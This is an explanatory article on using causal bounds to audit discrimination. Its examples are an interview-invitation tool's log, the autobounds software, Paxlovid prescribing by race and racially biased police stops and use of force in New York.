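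The approach is more promising when a system chooses among several offers. For example, a lender's software might decide whether to show borrowers a cheap loan next to an otherwise identical but more expensive one. If 90 percent of group A take the cheap loan, at least 90 percent were shown it. If 30 percent of group B take the expensive loan, they presumably weren't shown the cheap one, so at most 70 percent of group B were. The gap between the groups in being shown the cheap loan is then at least 20 percentage points. Choosing the expensive loan serves as the confirmed refusal that the interview log lacks. However, some borrowers may have been shown the cheap loan and overlooked it, in which case the 70 percent limit might not hold.

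Repeated choices can also help. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) shows that three or more choices by the same people can identify the distribution of hidden menus, if each person's menu stays the same and their choices from it are otherwise independent over time. For example, suppose a shop's app shows each customer a discount either every week or never, 30 percent of a group use the discount in any given week, and 15 percent use it in both of two weeks. If everyone who sees the discount is equally likely to use it, take-up is 15/30, or 50 percent, so the app must show it to 60 percent of the group for 30 percent to use it. If some customers are consistently more likely to use it than others, 60 percent is only a minimum, but that is still twice the 30 percent minimum from a single week. Most people apply for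 a given job only once, so this method is of little use for the interview log.

### From assumptions to an optimisation problem

With one gate and one assumption, an auditor can work out the bounds by hand. For harder cases, a computer can find them by sorting people into response types, defined by what they would do in each situation. In the interview example, each group contains four types, with shares $q_1$ to $q_4$: people the tool invited who would attend ($q_1$), people it invited who would stay away ($q_2$), people it refused who would have attended ($q_3$), and people it refused who would have stayed away ($q_4$). Group B's log fixes $q_1$ at 0.18, the shares must add up to 1, and a take-up floor requires that $q_1 \ge f(q_1 + q_2)$. The largest value of $q_1 + q_2$ that meets these conditions is the upper bound on group B's decision rate.

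Guilherme Duarte and colleagues automated this procedure in an algorithm called autobounds, published in 2024. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes it, the user supplies a diagram of which variables affect which others, the quantity of interest, any further assumptions and the data. The software expresses these in terms of the shares of response types and searches for the smallest and largest possible values of that quantity.

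The number of response types grows quickly. According to *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026), a variable with $c$ possible values, whose causes can combine in $d$ ways, has $c^d$ response types. If a yes-or-no invitation can depend on two groups and five levels of qualification, there are ten combinations and 1,024 types. If attendance can also depend on the invitation, it has twenty combinations and more than a million types. The software drops types that the assumptions rule out to make the problem smaller.

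Some problems need only linear programming, which computers handle easily, and *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) shows how to recognise many of them from the diagram. Problems are harder when several hidden causes are independent of one another, because their probabilities multiply, as *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) explains, and the constraints become polynomials. For these problems, Autobounds divides the possibilities into regions and discards those that cannot contain the extreme value. If the user stops the search early, the bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

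Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, demonstrate the software on simulated data about college and voting. The true effect of college in the simulation is 13 percentage points. A conventional estimate that adjusts for parents' social status gives 72 points, because hidden factors also affect both college and voting. Without further assumptions, the bounds run from −16 to 84 points. The researchers then assume that, at any level of education, people with higher-status parents vote at least as often on average as people with lower-status parents. This narrows the bounds to 10 to 84 points, which establishes that college increases voting.

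Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, narrowed their bounds on the quality of conference reviews with a similar assumption. They assumed that a reviewer who matches a paper at least as well as another reviewer on every measure will review it at least as well. Such assumptions may be easier to defend than a precise number because they specify only the direction of a relationship.

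The software can also report that no combination of response types fits both the data and the assumptions. Cooper and colleagues found such a contradiction in one analysis from a study of bombing in Vietnam. A take-up floor alone cannot produce this contradiction because it is consistent with every log.

### Sampling error around a range

If the log covers only a sample, the ends of the range have margins of error too. Suppose the auditor has a random sample of 1,000 applicants from each group and assumes a take-up floor of 0.7. The estimated lower bound on the gap is then 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points.

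A 95 percent confidence interval can aim to cover either the whole range or just the true gap somewhere inside it. Cooper and colleagues credit this distinction to a 2004 paper by Guido Imbens and Charles Manski. To cover the whole range, the auditor extends each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives an interval from −0.1 to 29.6 points. But the true gap is a single number. When the range is wide, the gap can be close to only one end, so an interval for it can realistically miss on only one side. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is then enough, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 28.8 points. With the same log and the same assumption, one interval includes zero and the other doesn't, so an auditor should choose between them before seeing the results. (As the range shrinks towards a single point, the second multiplier rises back to 1.96.)

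Ordinary formulas work here because each end of the range depends smoothly on the two attendance rates. Often, though, a bound is the smaller or larger of several estimates. For example, an auditor might have two upper limits on group B's decision rate, one from a take-up floor and one from a trial with random invitations, both close to 26 percent. The smaller of two noisy estimates tends to be too small, because it is often the one that fell below its true value by chance.

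The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error, draws many samples of the same size from the original sample and measures how much the results vary. It treats a chance difference between the two limits as real, so its intervals can miss the true bounds much more often than they should.

Cooper and colleagues instead draw smaller samples without replacement, recompute the bounds in each and rescale the variation to the full sample size. By default, they draw subsamples of 100 from a sample of 1,000. In simulations, this made the part of the interval due to sampling error 3.8 to 7.1 times narrower than the original autobounds method did. The researchers present this as evidence that the method is useful in practice, not as proof that its intervals cover the truth as often as they should, and they warn that it may do worse with 100 observations or fewer. The improvement matters little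 when the range is wide. In the college example, sampling error adds only about two points at each end of a range that is 100 points wide.

### Breaking points

The main objection to assumptions about take-up is that the auditor may be assuming the answer. If the auditor assumes equal take-up, the ratio of attendance rates equals the ratio of decision rates. Even a floor on take-up, which seems a more modest assumption, can determine the result. In the example, the bounds establish a gap with a floor of 0.7 but not with a floor of 0.5. An expert for the applicants could choose 0.7 and an expert for the employer 0.5, and both choices would be consistent with the log.

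The usual reply is to report the breaking point, the value at which the conclusion fails, and let readers judge it. In the interview example, the tool invited the two groups at equal rates only if invitees from group B attended 0.6 times as often as invitees from group A. This ratio follows from the log and the strict gate, with no assumption about take-up. The breaking point for group B's take-up is 60 percent if everyone invited from group A attended, 48 percent if 80 percent did, and 30 percent if half did. If group A's take-up is well below 100 percent, reporting only the 60 percent figure would make the finding look more fragile than it is.

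Breaking points can expose a weak result. Cooper and colleagues re-examined a Michigan experiment in which researchers sent people letters before the August 2006 primary, saying that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. A later study used the letters to argue that voting is habit-forming, since people who received them also voted more often that November. The argument requires that the letters affected November turnout only by getting people to vote in August. If that fails for slightly more than 1 percent of people, the data no longer show whether voting in August made people more or less likely to vote in November, because the letters raised November turnout by only about 1.1 percentage points and a direct effect on a few people could account for all of it.

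Other results are less sensitive to their assumptions. Kamat first assumed that no child would score lower on tests after Head Start than after home care or another preschool. Under that assumption, a Head Start offer raised the scores of the children who took it up by between 0.21 and 0.50 standard deviations on average. Kamat could still conclude that scores rose when the assumption had to hold for only 80 percent of children.

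The reply answers the charge that the auditor has hidden the conclusion in an assumption, but it doesn't show whether the true take-up ratio is above or below the breaking point. For the interview log, that depends on facts about the applicants. A ratio of 1.67 would be surprising if both groups live equally close to the office and have similar prospects elsewhere, but plausible if most of group B already have other job offers. For the log in which 90 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B attended, the ratio would have to be 90, and it is hard to think of a difference in commutes or job offers that could produce a ratio that large.

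## From a gap in decisions to disparate treatment

Suppose the auditor has good evidence that at least 70 percent of invited applicants attend, so the bounds establish that the tool invited group A more often. The employer can still reply that the tool ignores group and that group A's applicants are simply better qualified. Suppose the file also records whether each applicant's qualifications are high or low:

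| Qualifications | Share of A | Share of B | Attendance in A | Attendance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 25% | 36% | 36% |
| Low | 25% | 75% | 12% | 12% |
| All applicants | 100% | 100% | 30% | 18% |

Attendance is the same in both groups at each qualification level. The overall rates differ only because the groups have different mixes of qualifications: 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 12 = 30 for one group, and 0.25 × 36 + 0.75 × 12 = 18 for the other.

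If the floor of 0.7 holds at each qualification level, the tool invited between 36 and 51.4 percent of the highly qualified applicants in each group, and between 12 and 17.1 percent of the others. The gap between the groups could be from −15.4 to 15.4 points at the high level and from −5.1 to 5.1 at the low level, so the bounds don't establish a gap at either level. The overall gap is still at least 4.3 points.

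These results don't conflict. A tool that invites 45 percent of highly qualified applicants and 15 percent of the rest in both groups would produce exactly this log if 80 percent of invited people attend. It would invite 37.5 percent of group A and 22.5 percent of group B, a 15-point gap, without treating any applicant differently because of group. But the log doesn't rule out disparate treatment, because the tool could also have invited 50 percent of the highly qualified applicants in group A and only 36 percent of those in group B.

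### Comparing applicants with the same recorded features

Even a gap between equally qualified applicants is disparate treatment only under a further assumption: among people with the same recorded features, group is as good as random. Write $X$ for the recorded features. The assumption is that at every level $x$

$$P(D(A)=1 \mid G=A, X=x) = P(D(A)=1 \mid G=B, X=x)$$

and likewise for $D(B)$. In other words, if the tool had taken everybody for a member of group A, it would have invited the same share of both groups at each level. Group A's actual invitation rate at that level then tells the auditor how group B's applicants would have fared as members of A, and the decision gap at that level is the average effect of perceived group.

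Gaebler and colleagues give an example of how this assumption can fail. Prosecutors might read witness statements that are missing from the researchers' files, and such statements might be more common in cases with white suspects. An omitted factor is a problem only if it both influences the decision and differs between the groups. For people already selected at an earlier stage, such as by arrest, the assumption becomes what Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability, which is central to a dispute about police data. The assumption is easier to defend for software than for a prosecutor, because an auditor who has every input the software uses, apart from group, has omitted nothing.

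To compute the bounds, the auditor sorts applicants into cells, one for each combination of recorded features, works out the range for the gap in each cell, and averages the lower and upper limits separately. With a take-up floor $f$ and a weight $w(x)$ for each cell, the average effect lies between

$$\sum_x w(x)\left[y_A(x) - \frac{y_B(x)}{f}\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_x w(x)\left[\frac{y_A(x)}{f} - y_B(x)\right]$$

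where any rate divided by $f$ counts as 1 if it comes out higher. The weights determine whose treatment the average describes. With group B's mix of qualifications, the range is −7.7 to 7.7 points. With group A's mix it is −12.9 to 12.9.

Sorting people into cells requires the floor to hold in every cell. It could fail among highly qualified applicants, who may be the most likely to turn down an interview because they have other offers. Every cell also needs applicants from both groups. If nobody in group A has a certain combination of features, the log provides no evidence of how the tool would have treated group B applicants with those features had they appeared to be members of A.

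Averaging over qualification levels can also hide disparate treatment. Suppose group B's attendance is 18 percent at both levels of qualification and everything else stays the same, so the overall rates are still 30 and 18 percent. Among the highly qualified, the tool invited at least 36 percent of group A and at most 25.7 percent of group B, a gap of at least 10.3 points against B. Among the others, it invited at most 17.1 percent of group A and at least 18 percent of group B, a gap of at least 0.9 points in B's favour. If group is as good as random within each level, the auditor has established disparate treatment at both, in opposite directions. A tool that rewards qualifications only in group A could produce this pattern. Yet the bounds on the average effect on group B's applicants still run from −7.7 to 7.7 points.

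### Adding up two kinds of doubt

The file will often lack something that the tool reads. The auditor can then assume a limit on how much the missing features matter, just as with take-up. Imagine again that the tool had taken everyone for a member of group A, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference that could remain between the two groups' invitation rates within a cell. The tool would then have invited at least $d_A(x) - \delta$ of group B's applicants in that cell as members of A. It actually invited at most $y_B(x)/f$ of them, so the average effect of being taken for a member of B instead of A is a loss of at least

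$$y_A(x) - \frac{y_B(x)}{f} - \delta$$

The two doubts add up, because nothing in the log prevents both from being at their worst at once. For the highly qualified applicants in the second log, the raw difference in attendance is 18 points. The auditor can divide it between take-up and missing features:

| Floor on take-up among B's highly qualified applicants | Largest $\delta$ the finding survives, in points |
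|---|---|
| 100% | 18 |
| 90% | 16 |
| 80% | 13.5 |
| 70% | 10.3 |
| 60% | 6 |
| 50% | 0 |

An ordinary feature can account for a 10-point difference. Suppose the job involves some driving and the tool uses data on driving licences, which the auditor's file leaves out. If a licence raises an applicant's chance of an invitation by 40 points, and half of group A's highly qualified applicants have one but only a quarter of group B's do, licences alone produce a difference of that size. The finding would then barely hold with a floor of 0.7 and would fail with a floor of 0.6.

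### How many cases, and which ones

An average effect says little about how many individual decisions would have changed. In any cell, let $p$ be the share of people whom the tool would invite as members of A but refuse as members of B, and $q$ the share for whom the reverse is true. Everyone else gets the same decision either way. If group is as good as random within the cell, the decision gap is $p - q$, while the share of cases that depend on group is $p + q$. Since neither share can be negative,

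$$p + q \;\ge\; |p - q|$$

so at least as many cases depend on group as the size of the gap. When the gap itself is known only as a range, the auditor takes the value in the range closest to zero, does this in every cell and averages the results. For group B's applicants in the second log, this gives 0.25 × 10.3 + 0.75 × 0.9, or 3.2 percent. Out of 1,000 applicants, the tool decided about 32 cases or more differently because of group. In the first log the minimum is zero.

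*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives bounds of this kind for the share of people whom a change leaves worse off, and proves that they are sharp when computed within cells. The upper bound can be very high. If each of two versions of a web page gets clicks from half of the site's users, switching versions may affect nobody, or it may win over the half who didn't click before and lose the half who did. Similarly, a tool that invites half of each group could in principle be basing every decision on group membership. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) also uses recorded characteristics to narrow bounds on individual causation.

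The share equals the gap under monotonicity, the assumption that being taken for a member of B never helps anyone in the cell. That assumption is plausible for crude prejudice but less plausible for a statistical model, which may weigh the same information differently for different groups.

Even an auditor who knew the exact share couldn't tell who the people are. Of the 250 highly qualified applicants from group B, 45 attended, so the tool must have invited them. The other 205 include at least about 26 whom the tool refused but would have invited as members of A. They look the same on file as the rest of the 205. Identifying them would require both $D_i(A)$ and $D_i(B)$ for each person, which an auditor with access to the software might get by rerunning the files with the group changed.

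This matters to a refused applicant who wants to sue. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, bounded the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause. If the cause is as good as randomly assigned, this probability is at least $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the outcome's rate with the cause divided by its rate without it. Courts have often required $RR$ to be above 2, which guarantees a probability above one half and so meets the "more probable than not" standard. In the example, the tool refused at least 74.3 percent of group B's highly qualified applicants and at most 64 percent of group A's, so $RR$ is at least 1.16. The probability that a refused applicant from group B would have been invited as a member of A is therefore at least 14 percent. The auditor can show that the tool wronged somebody, but no single applicant could win a lawsuit on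 the 14 percent figure alone.

Researchers can better identify which deciders discriminate when each one makes several decisions. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) uses experiments in which researchers sent each employer several fictitious applications for the same job. In one experiment with four applications per job, at least half of the employers that called back one, two or three applicants were discriminating by race. Among employers that called back nobody, the share could be as low as 5 percent.

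### Who received Paxlovid

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, applied bounds to real medical records with important features missing. They asked whether Black, White and Asian patients in the United States with equal need for Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, were equally likely to get it. Unlike the interview log, these records show who received the drug, but they don't show patients' need for it.

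They measured what they call the treatment rate among the needy,

$$P(T=1 \mid Y(0)=1)$$

where $T=1$ means that a patient received Paxlovid and $Y(0)=1$ means that the patient would have died without it. Nobody can observe both in the same person.

Byun and colleagues therefore turned to patients from before Paxlovid was available. None of them could have received it, so their deaths show how dangerous the disease was without the drug. To use these patients, one must assume that people with the same recorded characteristics had the same risk of dying untreated in both periods. One must also assume that, within each racial group, the mix of characteristics among patients who would die untreated did not change between the periods. The first assumption is questionable for COVID-19 because a new variant or a vaccination campaign could have changed the risk, and the recorded characteristics were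 age and six medical conditions but not vaccination.

The main theorem rests on simple counting. Suppose that 90 out of 100 patients would die untreated and that doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 can be patients who would have survived anyway, so at least 40 of the 90 needy patients received treatment, and at most 50 did. The treatment rate among the needy is between 44 and 56 percent, however the doctors chose. For any treatment rate $t$ and untreated death rate $m$, it is between

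$$\max\left(0, \frac{t+m-1}{m}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{t}{m}\right)$$

Byun and colleagues apply this within cells of similar patients and average the results over the characteristics of those who died in the earlier period. Using cells can narrow the bounds considerably. If doctors treat 30 percent of patients and 30 percent would die untreated, doctors could have treated anywhere from none to all of the patients who needed treatment. But if half the patients are old, with 60 percent treated and 60 percent who would die untreated, and both rates are zero among the young half, then all the patients who needed treatment are old, and doctors must have treated at least a third of them.

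The patients came from a national database that pools records from 76 centres. After the researchers applied the eligibility rules for the drug, 87,584 patients remained from the period before Paxlovid and 77,412 from the period after.

| Group | Received Paxlovid | Died, before the drug was available |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Black | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Black patients had the highest death rate and were the least likely to get the drug. But the bounds were useless without further assumptions, because when doctors treat 8.1 percent of patients and 1.7 percent would die untreated, the treated group may include all of the patients who would otherwise die or none of them.

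The researchers then limited the influence of unrecorded features. They assumed that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would die untreated and those who would survive differ in their chance of treatment by a factor of at most $\gamma$, in either direction. Under that assumption, needy Black patients were less likely to receive Paxlovid than needy White patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.11, and less likely than needy Asian patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.21. For comparison, they left diabetes out of the recorded characteristics and found that it changed a patient's chance of treatment by a factor of 1.09. They concluded that an unmeasured feature would have to matter more than diabetes to explain the disparities.

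The Black–White result only narrowly clears this benchmark, which may be too low, because diabetes is a single diagnosis while $\gamma$ has to cover everything a doctor might notice about how ill someone is. If doctors were 20 percent more likely to treat patients who were going to die, the bounds for Black and White patients would overlap. However, the bounds allow the missing features to work in opposite directions in the two groups. At a $\gamma$ just above 1.11, these features could explain the disparity only if doctors favoured the sickest of their Black patients and neglected the sickest of their White patients, which is hard to believe.

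A disparity among equally needy patients still isn't necessarily disparate treatment. Black patients may have lived further from clinics that prescribed Paxlovid, or tested positive too late to take it. The records also don't show who was offered the drug, only who received it. A patient who declined it presumably counts as untreated, so the recorded "treatment" is partly a downstream choice, and take-up is a problem here too.

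### What "all else equal" leaves out

Comparing applicants with equal qualifications may not isolate the effect of group, because people's schools, addresses and work histories depend partly on their race. Some scholars argue that such things are part of what race is. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes this argument about sex, starting from the example of religion. Being religious consists of having certain beliefs and practices, so it would be odd to say that it causes them. Anyone who draws an arrow from "sex" to "choice of department" in a causal diagram treats the two as separate things, and assumes that sex would still mean the same in a society where it had nothing to do with such choices.

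If this is right, it's unclear what an auditor is doing when they change an applicant's race and leave the rest of the file alone. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, call this the modularity problem, because causal models require being able to change a cause separately from everything else. The problem also affects the law. In a 2020 decision they quote, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

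Their solution is to describe race at two levels, as one can describe a colour. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it pecks both because the object is crimson and because it is red. In the same way, race can cause a decision when a change in the features that make up race changes the decision. The analyst has to state which features those are, and critics can then dispute the list.

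In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that both sides of the dispute wrongly assume that a causal effect of race must hold all else equal. For example, a study of a prosecutor reading arrest files could compare a Black and a White suspect from the same poor, largely Black neighbourhood, or it could compare suspects who each come from a neighbourhood typical of their group. Leavitt shows that both comparisons define proper causal effects and that the same randomised experiment can estimate either. The first is an all-else-equal effect and the second is a within-race effect. Mixed effects hold some features fixed and let others vary with race.

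The estimated effect of ethnicity can depend on whether other traits are held fixed or allowed to differ between groups as they do in reality. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which Hispanic Americans heard a campaign speech by a fictional politician, either Josh Martin, described as White, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. In two versions the politician spoke some Spanish, with either an American or a native accent. On a scale from 0 to 1, listeners gave both men 0.49 with the American accent. With the native accent, they gave Martin 0.63 and Martínez 0.62. Ethnicity therefore made almost no difference when accent was fixed, with an all-else-equal effect of −0.01. But among real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish, 96 percent of the Anglos had an American accent and 83 percent of the Hispanics had a native one. When Leavitt weighted the accents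 to match these shares, the Hispanic candidate had an advantage of 0.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15).

In the first interview log, too, the same data and assumptions lead to different conclusions depending on how the effect is defined. Suppose again that take-up is at least 70 percent and group is as good as random within each level of qualification. If the auditor holds qualifications equal, the bounds on the effect include zero. If each group keeps its own mix of qualifications, the effect is the overall decision gap, and the bounds show that it is at least 4.3 points.

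Defining disparate treatment as a difference between $D_i(A)$ and $D_i(B)$ for the same file requires the first comparison. The second would find an "effect of group" even in a tool that never uses group and scores only qualifications. Most lawyers would discuss that effect as disparate impact, which is a strong reason not to use the second comparison in a treatment claim. But if a tool marks people down for living in certain neighbourhoods, and someone chose that rule because of who lives there, holding everything equal will hide it, because the comparison is then between applicants from the same neighbourhood.

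Some researchers avoid choosing by reporting the parts separately. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this for loan terms such as amount and interest rate. Its total disparity lets an applicant's salary and savings change with sex or race, while its direct disparity holds them fixed. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) computes ranges for three components of the racial difference in COMPAS scores, which predict whether defendants will reoffend. The direct effect is the effect of race on the score itself, the indirect effect runs through things that race influences, such as a criminal record, and the "spurious" effect comes from shared causes, such as birthplace. The paper reports a positive spurious effect for African-American defendants.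 A spurious effect shows unequal scores but doesn't show that the software would have scored the same defendant differently under another racial label.

In practice, auditors choose a definition when they choose the cells. If a job requires a degree but doesn't depend on where people live, an auditor can sort applicants by degree alone and let addresses vary between the groups. If a tool penalises addresses, the audit would then count the resulting gap against it, whereas sorting by both degree and address would excuse it. Byun and colleagues similarly compared patients in equal need and let everything else differ. Leavitt finds the same approach in health care research, where one common standard accepts differences in treatment that reflect patients' needs or preferences but not those that reflect income.

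## Police records that omit the first decision

An officer on patrol sees many people and stops a few. The police file lists each stop, with the person's race and any search or use of force, but not the people the officer saw and let pass. The interview log, by contrast, has a row for every applicant. We therefore can't calculate from the police file what share of each group officers stop, only how often they use force on the people they stop, which corresponds to the take-up rate in the interview example.

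Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out what can be learned from such a file about race and police use of force. Their unit of analysis is the encounter, which they define as any sighting of a civilian by an officer. They ask what would have happened if a person of another race had been in the same place at the same time, doing the same thing. This comparison takes patrol locations as given, so it doesn't count a department's decision to send more officers to Black neighbourhoods as bias.

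### Four kinds of encounter

Knox and colleagues sort encounters by what the officer would do with a civilian of either race:

| | Would stop a white civilian | Would let a white civilian pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Would stop a minority civilian** | Always-stop (an assault) | Racial stop (jaywalking) |
| **Would let a minority civilian pass** | Anti-white stop | Never-stop (nothing suspicious) |

Statisticians call these response types principal strata. Nobody can tell which type a particular stop is, because the officer met only one person. But stops of minority civilians consist of always-stops and racial stops, while stops of white civilians consist of always-stops and any anti-white stops. Comparing the two groups therefore means comparing different kinds of incident.

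Suppose officers have 1,000 encounters with Black civilians and 1,000 with white civilians, in identical circumstances. In each group, 100 encounters are serious and 100 are minor. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters, but only Black civilians in the minor ones.

| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious encounters: stops | 100 | 100 |
| Serious encounters: uses of force | 44 | 40 |
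| Minor encounters: stops | 100 | 0 |
| Minor encounters: uses of force | 16 | 0 |
| **All stops on file** | **200** | **100** |
| **Uses of force on file** | **60 (30% of stops)** | **40 (40% of stops)** |

Officers used force on 60 Black civilians and only 40 white civilians in the same situations, but an analyst who sees only the rows in bold might conclude that officers are harsher on white people. This is because minor stops seldom lead to force and so lower the average for Black civilians.

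### What the method bounds

Write $t_B$ and $t_W$ for the shares of stopped Black and white civilians on whom officers used force, and $\rho$ for the share of stops of Black civilians that are racial stops. If white people had been in those encounters instead, officers would have let them pass and used no force. In the remaining encounters, officers would have stopped the white people too and used force at the rate $t_W$. The effect of race on force among stopped Black civilians is therefore

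$$t_B - (1-\rho)\,t_W = (t_B - t_W) + \rho\, t_W$$

The term in brackets on the right is the conventional estimate, and $\rho\,t_W$ is the correction for biased stops. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the effect is $0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.40$, or 10 percentage points, so 20 of the 60 uses of force against Black civilians happened because of race. The conventional estimate is minus 10 points.

For stops of both races together, the analyst also needs to know how often officers would have used force in their stops of white civilians if those civilians had been Black. Those stops were all always-stops, but the file doesn't separate always-stops of Black civilians from racial stops. In the example, the force rate in always-stops of Black civilians could be anything from 30 to 60 percent, assuming it is at least as high as in racial stops. The average effect across all 300 stops is then between 3.3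 and 13.3 points, and the true value is 8.

These bounds apply to force among stops, not to the decision to stop someone. Knox and colleagues point out that police records alone give almost no information about $\rho$, since any value in $[0, 1)$ could produce the same records. An analyst has to get $\rho$ from another source, and the method then gives the corresponding range of effects on force. Estimating the effect across all encounters, including those without a stop, would also require a count of encounters with each group.

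One of the method's four assumptions is that police records include every use of force. Knox and colleagues find this plausible for large departments such as New York's, which requires officers to report force, although minor force is more likely to go unreported.

Monotonicity here means that officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass. This assumption could fail if a white person looks out of place in a mostly Black neighbourhood and an officer suspects them of coming to buy drugs. Knox and colleagues repeated their analysis excluding stops for suspected drug deals and got similar results.

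They also assume relative severity, meaning that officers use force at least as often in always-stops as in racial stops. This seems plausible because officers probably use force at least as often against people committing assault as against jaywalkers.

The last assumption is that, given the recorded circumstances, officers meet minority and white civilians in objectively similar situations. Nobody can test this without data on the people officers encountered but did not stop. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that the bounds would be too wide to be useful without it. Conventional studies need it too, and to measure the effect of race among stops, they must also assume that $\rho$ is zero.

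### A floor on the share of racial stops

An outcome test compares how often decisions about two groups turn out to be right. For police stops, this is the hit rate, the share of stops that produce evidence of the suspected crime. Goel, Rao and Shroff estimated in 2016 that the hit rate in New York was 3.8 percent for white suspects and 2.5 percent for Black suspects in similar situations.

Knox and colleagues use these rates to derive a lower bound on $\rho$. Under monotonicity, every stop of a white civilian is an always-stop, so always-stops have a hit rate of 3.8 percent. If always-stops of Black civilians do equally well, racial stops must be pulling their average down to 2.5 percent. They pull it down the most if they never find anything, in which case

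$$(1-\rho) \times 3.8 = 2.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = 0.34$$

If racial stops sometimes find evidence, more of them are needed to lower the average that far. So if the assumptions hold, at least 34 percent of stops of Black civilians were racial stops.

Knox and colleagues derived another estimate from a 2007 study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which compared stops with each group's arrests in the previous year. Arrest rates could not account for 32 percent of stops of Black civilians or 35 percent of stops of Hispanic civilians. Knox and colleagues consider these figures conservative, because earlier discrimination probably inflated minority arrest rates. Two different methods gave similar estimates, 32 and 34 percent, which is reassuring, but both rely on records from the same police department.

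### Force in New York

Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed in a 2019 study of police use of force. Fryer compared stopped people of different races after adjusting for recorded circumstances. The table gives estimates for Black and Hispanic civilians together.

| | Conventional estimate | Corrected for biased stops |
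|---|---|---|
| People whom police handcuffed because of racial bias | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Uses of any force because of racial bias | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Share of all force against these groups | 10% | 39% |

About three-quarters of the 307,000 comes from the correction $\rho\,t_W$, which depends on around a third of stops being racial stops. A reader who doubts that share should also doubt most of the total. But the conventional figure of 75,000 assumes that there were no racial stops at all, which is much harder to believe.

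The correction can also reveal effects that the conventional method misses. The conventional estimate is that being Hispanic led to 2.4 more cases per 1,000 stops of police pushing someone against a wall, a difference that sampling error could explain. The corrected estimate is at least 26 more cases per 1,000 stops.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later published a corrigendum. They had reported setting $\rho$ to 0.32 for Black civilians, but a coding error made them use 0.35, the figure for Hispanic civilians. Their original bounds on the effect of being Black, per 1,000 stops, are therefore valid for a $\rho$ of 0.35. In the corrigendum, they give revised bounds for 0.32 and report that no substantive conclusion changes. This is plausible because the bias correction is proportional to $\rho$ and shrinks by only about 9 percent.

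### Where the conclusion comes from

In June 2026, Cooper and colleagues, who include two of the original authors, reran the analysis with the autobounds software to see which assumptions mattered most. They compared Black and white civilians, counted any use of force, and didn't adjust for the circumstances of the stop. They kept $\rho$ at 0.32 throughout.

| Assumptions | Bounds on the effect of race on force, among stops |
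|---|---|
| All four | 0.106 to 0.121 |
| Without relative severity | 0.074 to 0.121 |
| Without monotonicity | −0.237 to 0.207 |
| At most 5% of stops of white civilians are anti-white | 0.020 to 0.207 |

With all four assumptions, race accounts for between 10.6 and 12.1 uses of force per 100 stops. Dropping the relative severity assumption changes this range little, because the assumption concerns only how officers would have treated Black civilians in the encounters where they stopped white ones, and stops of white civilians are a small part of the file. The assumption also rules out only low values, so the upper bound stays at 12.1 without it.

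Without monotonicity, the conclusion no longer follows, because the data fit a large bias in either direction. The calculation uses stops of white civilians to infer how officers treat white people in always-stop encounters. If some of those stops were anti-white, most of the recorded force could have happened in them, or almost none, so the records no longer show how officers treat white people in always-stop encounters.

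The finding that race increases force therefore depends on an assumption about whom officers stop, which can't be checked with the stop file. The assumption doesn't have to hold perfectly, since the effect remains positive if up to 5 percent of stops of white civilians are anti-white. But at 5 percent the lower bound has fallen from 0.106 to 0.020, so it would probably reach zero at a share not much higher. It is more plausible that anti-white stops were rare in New York in those years than that they never happened, but a critic who thinks that one in ten stops of white people was anti-white could reasonably reject the conclusion. The reanalysis also fixed $\rho$, so it doesn't show how wide the bounds would be if both $\rho$ and monotonicity were uncertain.

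### Discrimination by a second decider

Gaebler and colleagues argue that biased stops or arrests needn't prevent researchers from measuring discrimination at a later stage. Their case is strongest when a different person makes the later decision, as in their example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest report. Changing the suspect's race in the report just before the prosecutor reads it can't affect the arrest, which has already happened. An experiment that did this would measure discrimination by the prosecutor, however biased the arrests were, and it should include exactly the people police arrested.

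To estimate the same quantity from ordinary records, researchers need subset ignorability, which here means that race is as good as random among arrested people whose files look the same. This holds if researchers have everything the prosecutor reads, even if they don't know why the officer made the arrest.

Gaebler and colleagues tested this in simulations where both officers and prosecutors discriminated. When the analysis included the police report, its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true amount of discrimination by prosecutors 94 to 96 percent of the time, even when arrests were heavily biased. Without the report, they contained it only 1 to 30 percent of the time.

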